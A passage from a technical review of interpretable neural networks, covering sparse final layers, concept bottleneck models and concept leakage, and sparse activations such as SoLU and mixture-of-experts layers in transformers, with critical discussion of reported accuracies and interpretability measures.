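A short list of features helps only if someone can tell what each one responds to. Wong and colleagues used two existing tools to find this out. Feature visualisation adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the feature's value is as high as possible. LIME takes the real photograph with the highest value and finds the regions that raise that value. For text, they averaged LIME's score for each word over the sentences containing it and drew the 30 strongest words as a word cloud.

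These tools show extremes or averages. The photograph that gives a feature its most extreme value may show a feather, even if something else produces the feature's middling values, which also enter the sum. If the feature is polysemantic, a single picture shows only one of its meanings. Wong and colleagues show one photograph per feature, though they found it representative of the next few most extreme ones. A word cloud also drops context, so it can't show whether "good" has the same effect after "not".

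On ordinary networks, feature visualisation also tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that mean nothing to people, so the software penalises them. If the network responds to these patterns, the penalty makes the picture more plausible but less faithful to the network.

Wong and colleagues avoided some of this by taking most of their published pictures from an adversarially trained network, which is trained on images altered to fool it. Its features look more sensible to people, but its ImageNet accuracy with a dense final layer was 61.2%, 13 points below the ordinary network's. That drop is much larger than the one caused by sparsity, and the comparison of dense and sparse layers doesn't include it.

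### Can people predict the model?

Wong and colleagues ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, participants saw five features that a layer used for an ImageNet class, each shown as an artificial picture with its weight. Without being told the class, they picked which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the one to which the model assigned the highest probability for that class, regardless of what the photograph showed. Each layer had 1,000 tasks covering 100 classes, and five people attempted each task.

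Participants were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3%. When the correct photograph belonged to a different class, they still scored 57.3% with the sparse layer and 30.6% with the dense one, so they were not just recognising the object. This is better evidence than the preference votes for attention heatmaps, because the answers are checked against the model's behaviour.

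Two details limit the result. The sparse layer used 39 features per class on average, so the five that people saw were about an eighth of the total. Five were probably a far smaller share of the dense layer's features, and some of the gap must come from how much of the sum people saw. The network was also the adversarially trained one, which classified only 57.7% of ImageNet correctly with this sparse layer. No network in the study had both 72% accuracy and the 63% success rate in prediction.

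### Spurious correlations and mistakes

The second experiment used the ordinary network. Participants saw six photographs, three from each of two classes that shared a feature, and said whether the photographs had a pattern in common and whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They found a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. The patterns included chain-link fences for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When Wong and colleagues pasted fences and water into other photographs, the sparse model changed its answer to "ballplayer" and "snorkel", and the dense model sometimes did too. They made these examples by hand and gave no success rate.

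The evidence from text is firmer. Toxic-BERT, a classifier of abusive comments, is known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of abuse. In the sparse version, such words made up 27% of the word clouds for features that signal toxicity, but only 7.5% in the dense version, even among the ten features with the largest weights.

A debiased version of the classifier no longer did this, but identity words filled 43% of the word clouds for features that count against toxicity. This suggested that adding such a word would make an abusive comment look harmless. Wong and colleagues tested this by appending "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse model had caught, and 74.4% of them then passed as non-toxic. With the original dense layer, 62.2% passed. The sparse layer had therefore led the researchers to a fault that was also in the dense network, the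 one people actually use.

For misclassified photographs, the linear readout allows an exact diagnosis. If the model predicts class p and the right class is l, feature i contributes

γᵢ = (weight for p − weight for l) × value of feature i

to the gap between the two logits. Setting the feature with the largest γ to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet, and 26% in the adversarially trained network. In the third experiment, participants judged that this feature's picture matched the misclassified photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. They usually had no trouble seeing what had triggered the mistake. As a repair, though, the method is useless, because finding the culprit requires knowing the right answer, and the same feature may be needed for other photographs.

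### Five features per class

Thirty features are still a lot to name and keep in mind. Pushing the elastic net down to five per class while leaving the encoder alone lowers ImageNet accuracy to 58.0%. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, therefore let the encoder adapt. They build what they call an SLDD-Model in three steps:

1. They train an ordinary network with an extra term in the loss that rewards features for responding to different parts of the picture. (For ImageNet, they skip this step and take an existing network.)
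2. They select 50 of the 2,048 features and use Wong and colleagues' solver to connect each class to about five of them.
3. They freeze this final layer and train the encoder further, so that the 50 features adjust to their new jobs.

On ImageNet, accuracy was 44.8% after the second step and 72.8% after the third, compared with 76.1% for the dense network. Almost all of the recovery comes from changing the opaque part of the network. The result is a new network with a short final layer, so its explanations don't apply to the original network.

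The limit of 50 features accounts for most of the remaining loss in accuracy. With all 2,048 features available and still only five per class, accuracy was 76.7% on ImageNet, after extra training that the dense network did not get. On photographs of 200 bird species, it was 86.5%, compared with 86.6% for the dense network. But many features are then used by only one class, and explaining "cowbird" by a feature that responds only to cowbirds just restates the answer. Using fewer features than classes forces classes to share features.

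Counting features can therefore mislead, as Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn show in *Q-SENN* (2023). They fitted sparse layers to two published versions of ResNet-50. The newer version was more accurate with fewer features, reaching 66% on ImageNet with 1.1 features per class, while the older one reached 58% with 4.7. But the newer version's features were already close to being class labels. In its original dense layer, a single feature out of 2,048 supplied 44% of the evidence for an average prediction, compared with 3% in the older version.

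Q-SENN allows only three weights in its final layer, +α, 0 and −α, and alternates several times between refitting that layer and training the encoder. The TravelingBirds dataset pairs each species with a particular background in training and breaks the link in testing. Q-SENN was 67.3% accurate on it and the dense network 39.4%, probably because using only five shared features per class limits how much Q-SENN can memorise backgrounds.

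Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested how well CLIP, a model that links images with text, can name Q-SENN's features. For each feature, CLIP chose the best description from 312 attributes such as "red wing". Measured against human annotations of the photographs, its choice ranked 43rd on average, while a random choice would rank about 156th. Among attributes of the same type, such as wing colours, its average rank was 2.7, against 7.3 for chance. The automatic names are therefore much better than guesses but still often wrong. Some features may have no correct name on the list.

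### Choosing the five by optimisation

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the final layer further. Each class gets exactly five features, each with a weight of 1, and no constant is added, so the class's logit is the sum of its five feature values. An optimisation program chooses the 50 features and assigns them to classes at the same time. It favours features that correlate with their classes, overlap little with one another and respond to small areas, and it never gives two classes the same five features.

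Comparing similar classes is then easy. If classes A and B share four features, those cancel, and

logit of A − logit of B = feature only A has − feature only B has

In one QPM model, Rottweilers and Dobermans differ only in a feature located on the head. The model mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a photograph where the head was out of view, the kind of error a reader would expect from the formula. But the formula can't establish that the feature responds only to heads, and Norrenbrock and colleagues accept that polysemantic neurons probably remain.

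Such near-twins are rare in QPM. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) requires more of them, and its model can also predict a group of classes when it can't tell them apart. For example, if a bird's red eye is hard to see, the model may return several black birds that share the clearer features. The table gives accuracy in percent for models built on ResNet-50. All the sparse models use about five features per class, and the last four draw them from a pool of 50.

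| Model | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Elastic net, encoder unchanged | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

Norrenbrock and colleagues say CHiQPM keeps 99% of the accuracy of black-box models. That is about right, but on birds the error rate rises from 13.4% to 14.7%, or roughly one extra mistake for every ten the black-box model makes. CHiQPM's readable groups also need nine species on average to include the right one 95% of the time, while a standard method that ignores the features needs 2.4.

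In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) return to using an unchanged encoder, in this case DINOv2, a large pretrained image transformer. They train a small network between it and a QPM layer. This scored 88.3% on birds and 94.0% on cars, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for an ordinary linear readout of DINOv2. However, that baseline is weak because it lacks the small network's non-linear layers and, as Zimmermann and colleagues note, did worse than the published linear readout, which uses more of DINOv2's outputs.

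Zimmermann and colleagues also report that 95% of the feature activity behind a prediction falls on or just around the bird, compared with 43% for the linear readout. They call this measure plausibility, which is a fitting name because it measures where the highlights fall, not what caused them. In a transformer, the numbers at each patch of the image also carry information from other patches, so a highlight on the beak is doubtful evidence that the beak mattered. They suggest that a larger version of DINOv2 was less accurate, at 86.5%, because its patches hold too little information about the whole picture. If so, some of the model's accuracy comes from this mixing of information across patches.

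## Layers of named concepts with sparse readouts (2022 to 2026)

In a concept bottleneck model, designers choose a list of concepts, such as "red wing" or "bone spur", before training. They then train one layer so that each of its outputs matches one concept, and the network has to make its prediction from that layer. With a sparse final layer, people have to name the features after training.

### From concepts to a prediction

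Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern deep networks. An encoder g turns the input x into predicted concept values ĉ = g(x), and a readout f turns those values into an answer. Every training example needs the correct answer y and the correct value c of each concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the true concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
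- In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f learns from the values that g predicts.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the error in the answer + λ × the error in the concepts.

With a small λ, joint training can distort the concepts whenever that improves the answer.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species. The X-ray task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space. The bird photographs had 112 attributes. The X-ray column shows the typical size of the error in the grade (the root mean square), and the bird column shows the percentage of mistakes.

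| Model | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5 |

On the X-rays, the concept layer did not hurt performance, and the sequential model needed only a quarter of the data to match the standard network. This was a favourable case, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, the joint model lost 2.4 points of accuracy and the other two lost more than six. Koh and colleagues call the results on both tasks "comparable" to the standard network's, but the word fits the X-rays better.

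A person can also correct the concepts. If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, they can change that value and run the readout again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the recorded true ones. Correcting two concepts lowered the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting bird attributes also helped substantially, although the simulation assumed that people never misidentify an attribute. Corrections helped independent models the most, because their readouts had learned from true values.

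One joint X-ray model, trained with λ = 0.01, got slightly worse when true concept values replaced its predicted ones. That should not happen if the layer contains only the named concepts.

### Concepts without hand-made labels

Few datasets come with a label for every concept. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore start from a trained encoder and leave it unchanged. For the concept "stripes", they collect 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, possibly from another dataset. They find the flat boundary that best separates the encoder's outputs for the two groups and take the vector c perpendicular to it. If h is the encoder's output for a new image, then

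value of "stripes" = (h · c) ÷ (c · c)

An elastic net then fits a sparse readout to these values. If there are no example images, CLIP can compute c from the word "stripes", because it represents text and images in the same space.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts learned from images, and to 60.0% with 527 concepts from CLIP. For skin lesions, only eight concepts gave an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On lesion images from a different collection, AUC fell from 0.821 to 0.736. Accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 also fell, from 88.8% to 77.7%, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues are generous in describing performance as comparable everywhere except CIFAR-100.

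To recover the loss, they offer an optional residual path, a second linear layer r that reads the encoder's output directly:

logit = readout(concepts) + r(h)

Adding the residual path r raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0%, the accuracy with the named concepts alone, to 68.0%. But r could classify images without any concepts, so the recovery reveals little about the concepts themselves. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that r changes the prediction mainly when the concept part is wrong, but they acknowledge that it may dominate if the concepts are insufficient.

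Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the whole process and extended it to ImageNet:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists important features of each class, things often seen around it and broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filters remove long phrases, near-duplicates and concepts that almost repeat a class name.
3. CLIP scores how well each concept matches each training image.
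4. A linear layer on the unchanged encoder learns to produce values that follow these scores. Oikarinen and colleagues drop any concept that the layer reproduces poorly.
5. An elastic net fits a readout with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The sparse readout in the fourth column works directly on the encoder's unnamed features, with the same number of weights per class.

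| Dataset | Concepts | Original network | Sparse, unnamed features | Label-free concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| Birds | 211 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |

The named concepts lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 5 points, and on three of the datasets they did better than the unnamed features. Each model took at most 20 hours to build on a single GPU.

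The ImageNet row calls for caution because that model has 4,505 concepts but its encoder has only 2,048 features. The concept layer is therefore wider than the layer that feeds it and need not leave out any information. Some of the concept names are also doubtful. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) point out in *VLG-CBM* that the concepts included "loud music", which no photograph can show.

### How a concept can carry hidden information

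Suppose two bird species both have red wings. The true value of "red wing" is 1 for both, so it can't help to tell them apart. A jointly trained encoder might nevertheless output 0.61 for species A and 0.69 for species B. Anyone who reads the layer sees "red wing" in both cases, but the readout can compute

logit for B rather than A = 100 × (red wing − 0.65)

This is −4 for the first bird and +4 for the second, so the model names the right species with 98% confidence each time. The explanation "species B, because of the red wing" matches the model's arithmetic exactly, but it is false about the bird. The concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call concept leakage. This resembles the codes that word selectors can develop, except that the information is encoded in the size of a number instead of the choice of words.

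Leakage also makes corrections harmful. If an expert confirms that the wing is red by setting the value to 1, the logit becomes 35, and the model assigns every such bird to species B. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before training the readout would remove the code, but the model could then no longer use this concept to separate the species.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined models for Koh's X-ray and bird tasks. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues credit that paper with showing that jointly trained layers encode more than their concepts and with suggesting separate training as a remedy, but they show that separate training is not enough.

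They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an encoder to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, yet a second network used the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The encoder had not been trained to distinguish odd from even, but its scores varied with each image's distance from the boundary of "4" or "5", and that distance was related to which digit the image showed.

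Missing concepts make leakage worse. In an artificial task, the answer depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model only two. A network that received the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained concept model reached 0.999, so information about the third concept must have come through the scores for the others. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a larger gap, with 99.5% accuracy on one artificial dataset using graded scores and 48.6% using yes-or-no values.

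*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes separate training and yes-or-no values as still the usual remedies. Yes-or-no values offer much stronger protection, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about the digits.

### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026) turned the idea into two scores. Both use mutual information, I(a, b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The entropy, H(b), is the total uncertainty about b.

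The concepts-task leakage score asks how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] ÷ H(y))

In the red-wing example, the true value reveals nothing about which of the two species is in the picture, while the predicted score reveals everything, so CTL is 1. The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

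ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) ÷ √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) ÷ √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The measure is positive if, for example, the score for "red wing" gives more information about the score for "long beak" than the real attributes give about each other. Averaging it over concepts or pairs of concepts gives one figure for the whole model.

Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both scored 100% on the concepts and the answers. Replacing every concept score with its true value did not reduce the first model's accuracy but lowered the second's by 67 points. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model.

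They then compared the scores with the damage from such corrections, using at least 60 models on each of eight datasets. The correlation with CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and with ICL from 0.41 to 0.86. On the bird photographs, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. The correlations were weakest on skin lesions, and a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. The scores therefore help predict which models will respond badly to correction, but they don't replace testing the correction on the model.

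The experiments point to four causes:

- **Weak training on the concepts.** Raising λ reduces leakage, though not to zero. If λ is too large, the model may fail to learn the task, or leakage may rise again.
- **Values with too much room.** When the true concept is yes or no, unbounded logits leak more than probabilities do.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
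- **A readout that is too simple.** When the answer depended on the concepts in a non-linear way, a linear readout led to more leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

The last cause is a problem for the designs in this section because they are easy to follow only when the readout is linear. If a disease is likely when exactly one of two signs is present, no weighted sum of the two signs can express that rule. Joint training therefore rewards the encoder for putting the combination into the concept scores, which then no longer mean what their names suggest, even though the readout is still simple.

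Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier finding that these models classify birds about equally well with up to 90% of the concepts removed, so their accuracy is unlikely to come from the concepts. The models can also respond well to corrections despite severe leakage, partly because their training includes corrections. The usual test, which checks how a model responds to corrections, therefore doesn't work on them.

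Parisini and colleagues advise designers to begin without an encoder and fit several readouts to the true concept values, starting with a linear one. If even the most flexible readout is not accurate enough, the list of concepts is incomplete, and designers should either find more concepts or accept that the task doesn't suit this approach. Parisini and colleagues also recommend giving the concept values no more freedom than the labels have and using the leakage scores to choose λ.

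The same exercise shows that high accuracy can be a warning sign. A model that uses only its named concepts can't beat the best possible readout of their true values. If a model does beat that readout, as in the example with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.875, the extra accuracy is evidence of leakage. Label-free models usually can't be checked this way because the true values of their concepts aren't available. Parisini and colleagues expect them to leak as sequentially trained models do, but did not measure this.

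### Random concepts and a limit of five

Another check needs no concept labels. It replaces the named concepts with random ones and sees how much accuracy falls. Srivastava and colleagues proved what to expect when the encoder has d features and each of k "concepts" is a random weighted sum of them. For any linear classifier with weights w on the original features, a readout of the random concepts can reproduce its logit with

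expected squared error ≤ V × (1 − k ÷ d) × ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where V is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Two features are enough to see why. Suppose the original logit is 3h₁ − h₂, and two arbitrary mixtures carry the names "red wing" (2h₁ + h₂) and "long beak" (h₁ + h₂). Then

4 × red wing − 5 × long beak = 3h₁ − h₂

The original classifier is back, now with a plausible explanation attached.

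Such a reconstruction generally needs many concepts for each class. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero readout weights per class. The table below gives accuracy in percent at an NEC of 5. The first four columns show results with a CLIP encoder, and the last two show results with ordinary image networks.

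| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | ImageNet, ordinary | Birds, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6 | 29.5 | 18.0 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 68.9 |
| Label-free | 84.1 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 31.4 | 60.3 | 53.5 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 | 65.7 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 73.2 | 75.8 |

With an NEC limit of 5, named concepts usually outperform random ones. The difference shrinks with a looser limit. Averaged over NEC values from 5 to 30, random concepts reached 62.0% on ImageNet with the ordinary encoder, and label-free concepts reached 67.9%. In the last column, however, random concepts beat label-free ones by 15 points even at the limit of 5, probably because the encoder had already trained on these 200 species and even random mixtures of its features separate them well. Each encoder therefore needs a random baseline.

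Limiting the number of weights per class also makes explanations more complete. Software often displays only the five most important concepts, but when Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's decisions changed. For two other methods, 81% and 98% of decisions changed. For VLG-CBM, only 0.12% changed, as expected, because its readout already had about five weights per class.

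VLG-CBM's high accuracy may come partly from how it labels concepts. It gets the labels from Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects in photographs from written descriptions. For each training photograph, it searches only for concepts that a language model has listed for that photograph's class. A concept listed for only one species can therefore be marked present only in pictures of that species, so its training labels partly repeat the class label. Srivastava and colleagues' comparison can't separate this advantage from better recognition of the concepts.

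Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, checked whether the models' concept values were correct. They used artificial images of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture, in 36 classes. After training each model, they replaced its learned readout with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. If the concept values are right, this replacement should not make classification worse.

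| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with learned readout | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, as in VLG-CBM | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. All five models look almost perfect by the usual measure, because a learned readout can compensate for concepts that are consistently wrong. Random labelling errors mostly cancel out in training, but systematic ones, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, do not. The 4% is an extreme result, since plain shapes on a white background look nothing like the photographs Grounding DINO was trained on. Its labels for ordinary photographs are presumably better.

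Schmalwasser and colleagues add that this failure and leakage can each occur without the other. On CIFAR-100, they found that several published methods barely outperformed the same number of random concepts.

### Concept layers in language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to text. To classify reviews and news, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class and used a smaller model to score how similar each training text was to each concept. They then trained the language model RoBERTa, with an added concept layer, to reproduce these scores, and fitted the readout with an elastic net. On four datasets, the model was 0.9 to 5 points less accurate than an ordinary RoBERTa. After a step called automatic concept correction, its accuracy was within 0.6 points of the ordinary model's on all four and slightly higher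 on two.

The correction sets a concept's score to zero in every training text whose class differs from the one ChatGPT listed the concept for. For example, a negative restaurant review that praises the cooking gets a zero for "amazing flavors". This removes some wrong scores, but it also puts information about the class into the concept labels, much as VLG-CBM's search does. Classification accuracy would probably rise even if the concept scores became less accurate, so matching RoBERTa is poor evidence that the model became interpretable without losing accuracy.

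Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from their trained classifier of Yelp reviews, which changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about high prices. The concept therefore seems to have roughly the effect its name suggests, though Sun and colleagues don't say how common such complaints are among all negative reviews.

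Generating text is much harder, because no short list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues added a layer of named concepts, with an unnamed layer beside it, to the Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. For news, the named concepts were just the four topics in the dataset: world, sport, business and technology. Steerling-8B, from 2026, also adds a concept layer to a language model of this size.

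Without a constraint, the model could route everything through the unnamed layer and ignore the concepts. To discourage this, Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions uninformative. When they then set one concept to a high value, the generated text matched it in 76% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without the extra training.

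Sun and colleagues describe the text as similar in quality to that of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. Perplexity was 13.0 with the concept layer and 6.6 without it on Yelp reviews, and 18.3 and 12.5 on news. The scores with the layer are far below the level of about 500 that they associate with broken sentences, but the Yelp score is nearly double the one without it. The steering results show that the named concepts influence the topic or sentiment of the text, but almost everything else about the choice of words still depends on the unnamed layer and the opaque encoder behind it.

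## Sparse activations inside language models (2022 to 2026)

Other researchers have tried to make the inside of a language model readable instead of adding a layer of named concepts to it. They rely on activation sparsity, which means that almost all of a layer's neurons output zero for any given word, so a person has only a few active neurons to interpret.

### MLP layers and superposition

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention layers pass information between tokens. Each attention layer is followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes every token separately:

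MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

Here x is the token's list of numbers. Multiplying x by W_in gives one weighted sum for each neuron, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. W_out holds one fixed vector per neuron. The layer multiplies each neuron's value by its vector and adds the results to the token's list. Understanding a neuron therefore requires knowing both what activates it and how its vector affects later layers.

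*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes MLP layers as a major obstacle to understanding transformers because so many of their neurons are polysemantic. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, which works as long as few of them occur at the same time.

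Take two units, whose values may be negative, and three features. The network can give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer measures each feature by multiplying each of the two units' values by the matching component of that feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative sum with zero. If only A is present, the results are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the units hold (0.5, 0.87) and both features come out at 0.5, half their true strength. The network makes errors only when features coincide. But the first unit helps represent all three features, so anyone who studies it alone will find it polysemantic.

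If superposition is why neurons are hard to read, then polysemantic neurons are useful to the network, and removing them should make it worse. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists encouraging activation sparsity during training as one way to avoid superposition. Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and apply dictionary learning afterwards, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as the sum of a few entries from a dictionary much larger than the layer. The sum only approximates the layer's activity, so the entries may not be what the network uses.

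### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues changed only the function σ. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight among all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that uses one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes. A feature spread over four neurons as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors giving each feature its own neuron.

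SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to read, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of loss of performance. Elhage and colleagues then followed SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the values and divides by their standard deviation, and the loss disappeared. Models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters now performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Training was less than 1% slower. The comparison is unusually fair because the two kinds of model had the same size and settings and used almost the same compute.

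To measure readability, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart, at five model sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 snippets of text that activated it most strongly and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons on each side, a nine-point difference is about one standard error, so SoLU may not have made the largest model more readable. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this model's neurons represented more sophisticated concepts, which people may not be able to recognise in two minutes.

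They had firmer evidence in a model with a single layer, where each neuron affects the logits almost linearly. One neuron seemed to respond to base64, a way of encoding data as jumbled letters and digits. Its vector raised the logits of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of English words, as expected if the neuron does respond to base64. In larger models they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

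The normalisation step that rescued performance may also have undone part of the design. Suppose SoLU outputs (4, 0, 4, 0) for one feature and (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0) for another that it has suppressed. Normalisation turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1), so the next step receives the suppressed feature at full strength. A person reads the values before normalisation, where that feature looks negligible. In fact, softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and normalisation cancels that division:

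LN(x × softmax(x)) = LN(x × exp(x))

The network would behave identically if the neurons did not compete for a share of the total, although the exponential would still give large values more weight. The competition changes only the numbers people inspect. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features readable by hiding others. They still thought it worthwhile, because people could understand more neurons than before.

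They later became more pessimistic about their measure as well. A neuron's strongest activations show only whether it has one meaning when it is very active, and a design that rewards large activations can make these clearer without making the weaker ones clearer. They now say the measure is probably a poor guide for choosing architectures.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Judging neurons by eye is slow and subjective, so in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used chess, where the correct answers are known from the board. They trained small transformers to predict the next character in written game records, then measured how well the neurons in one layer indicated facts about the position. Their coverage score is the best F1 that any single neuron achieves for each fact, averaged over the facts. Their reconstruction score measures how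 well the neurons together recover the board.

Wider layers did better. Coverage reached 0.53 when layers had 16 times as many neurons as there were numbers in each token's list, instead of the usual four times. Adding a sparse autoencoder to the narrower network gave a coverage of 0.45 at a similar total size. Making most activations zero also usually helped, though the sparsest networks were not always the best.

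Very wide layers are expensive, and a mixture of experts is a cheaper way to get one. It replaces the MLP layer with several smaller MLPs, the experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token:

output = Σⱼ ωⱼ × expertⱼ(x)

Most of the weights ωⱼ are zero, so the layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which the neurons of the unused experts are switched off. But the neurons within a chosen expert can all be active at once. Yang and colleagues' MoE-X uses ReLU inside the experts, which cuts the average number of nonzero neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

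MoE-X also has a router that prefers the experts with the fewest active neurons. Counting them directly would mean running every expert, which defeats the purpose. The router instead treats the weights leading into an expert's D neurons as random draws from bell curves. The weighted sums at those neurons then follow a bell curve too, with some mean μ and standard deviation s, and the expected number above zero is

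D × Φ(μ ÷ s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 2,048 neurons, a ratio of 0 gives 1,024 active neurons and a ratio of −1.5 gives about 137. Despite the crude assumption, the router's scores tracked the true counts closely, with a correlation stronger than 0.95 in size.

The table shows the chess results for networks that use the same number of parameters per token.

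| Network | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GPT-2 style) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU did worse than the ordinary network on both scores. So did Monet, a 2024 design that also tried to give each expert a single meaning by using many small experts. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's method of choosing experts is the cause. Monet arranges the experts in a grid and combines a row score and a column score to get each expert's score. When a text raises the scores of the experts at (1, 1) and (2, 2), it also raises those of the experts at (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the experts can't specialise independently. Yang and colleagues did not test this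 explanation, and results from one layer of a small chess model are weak evidence against a design meant for language.

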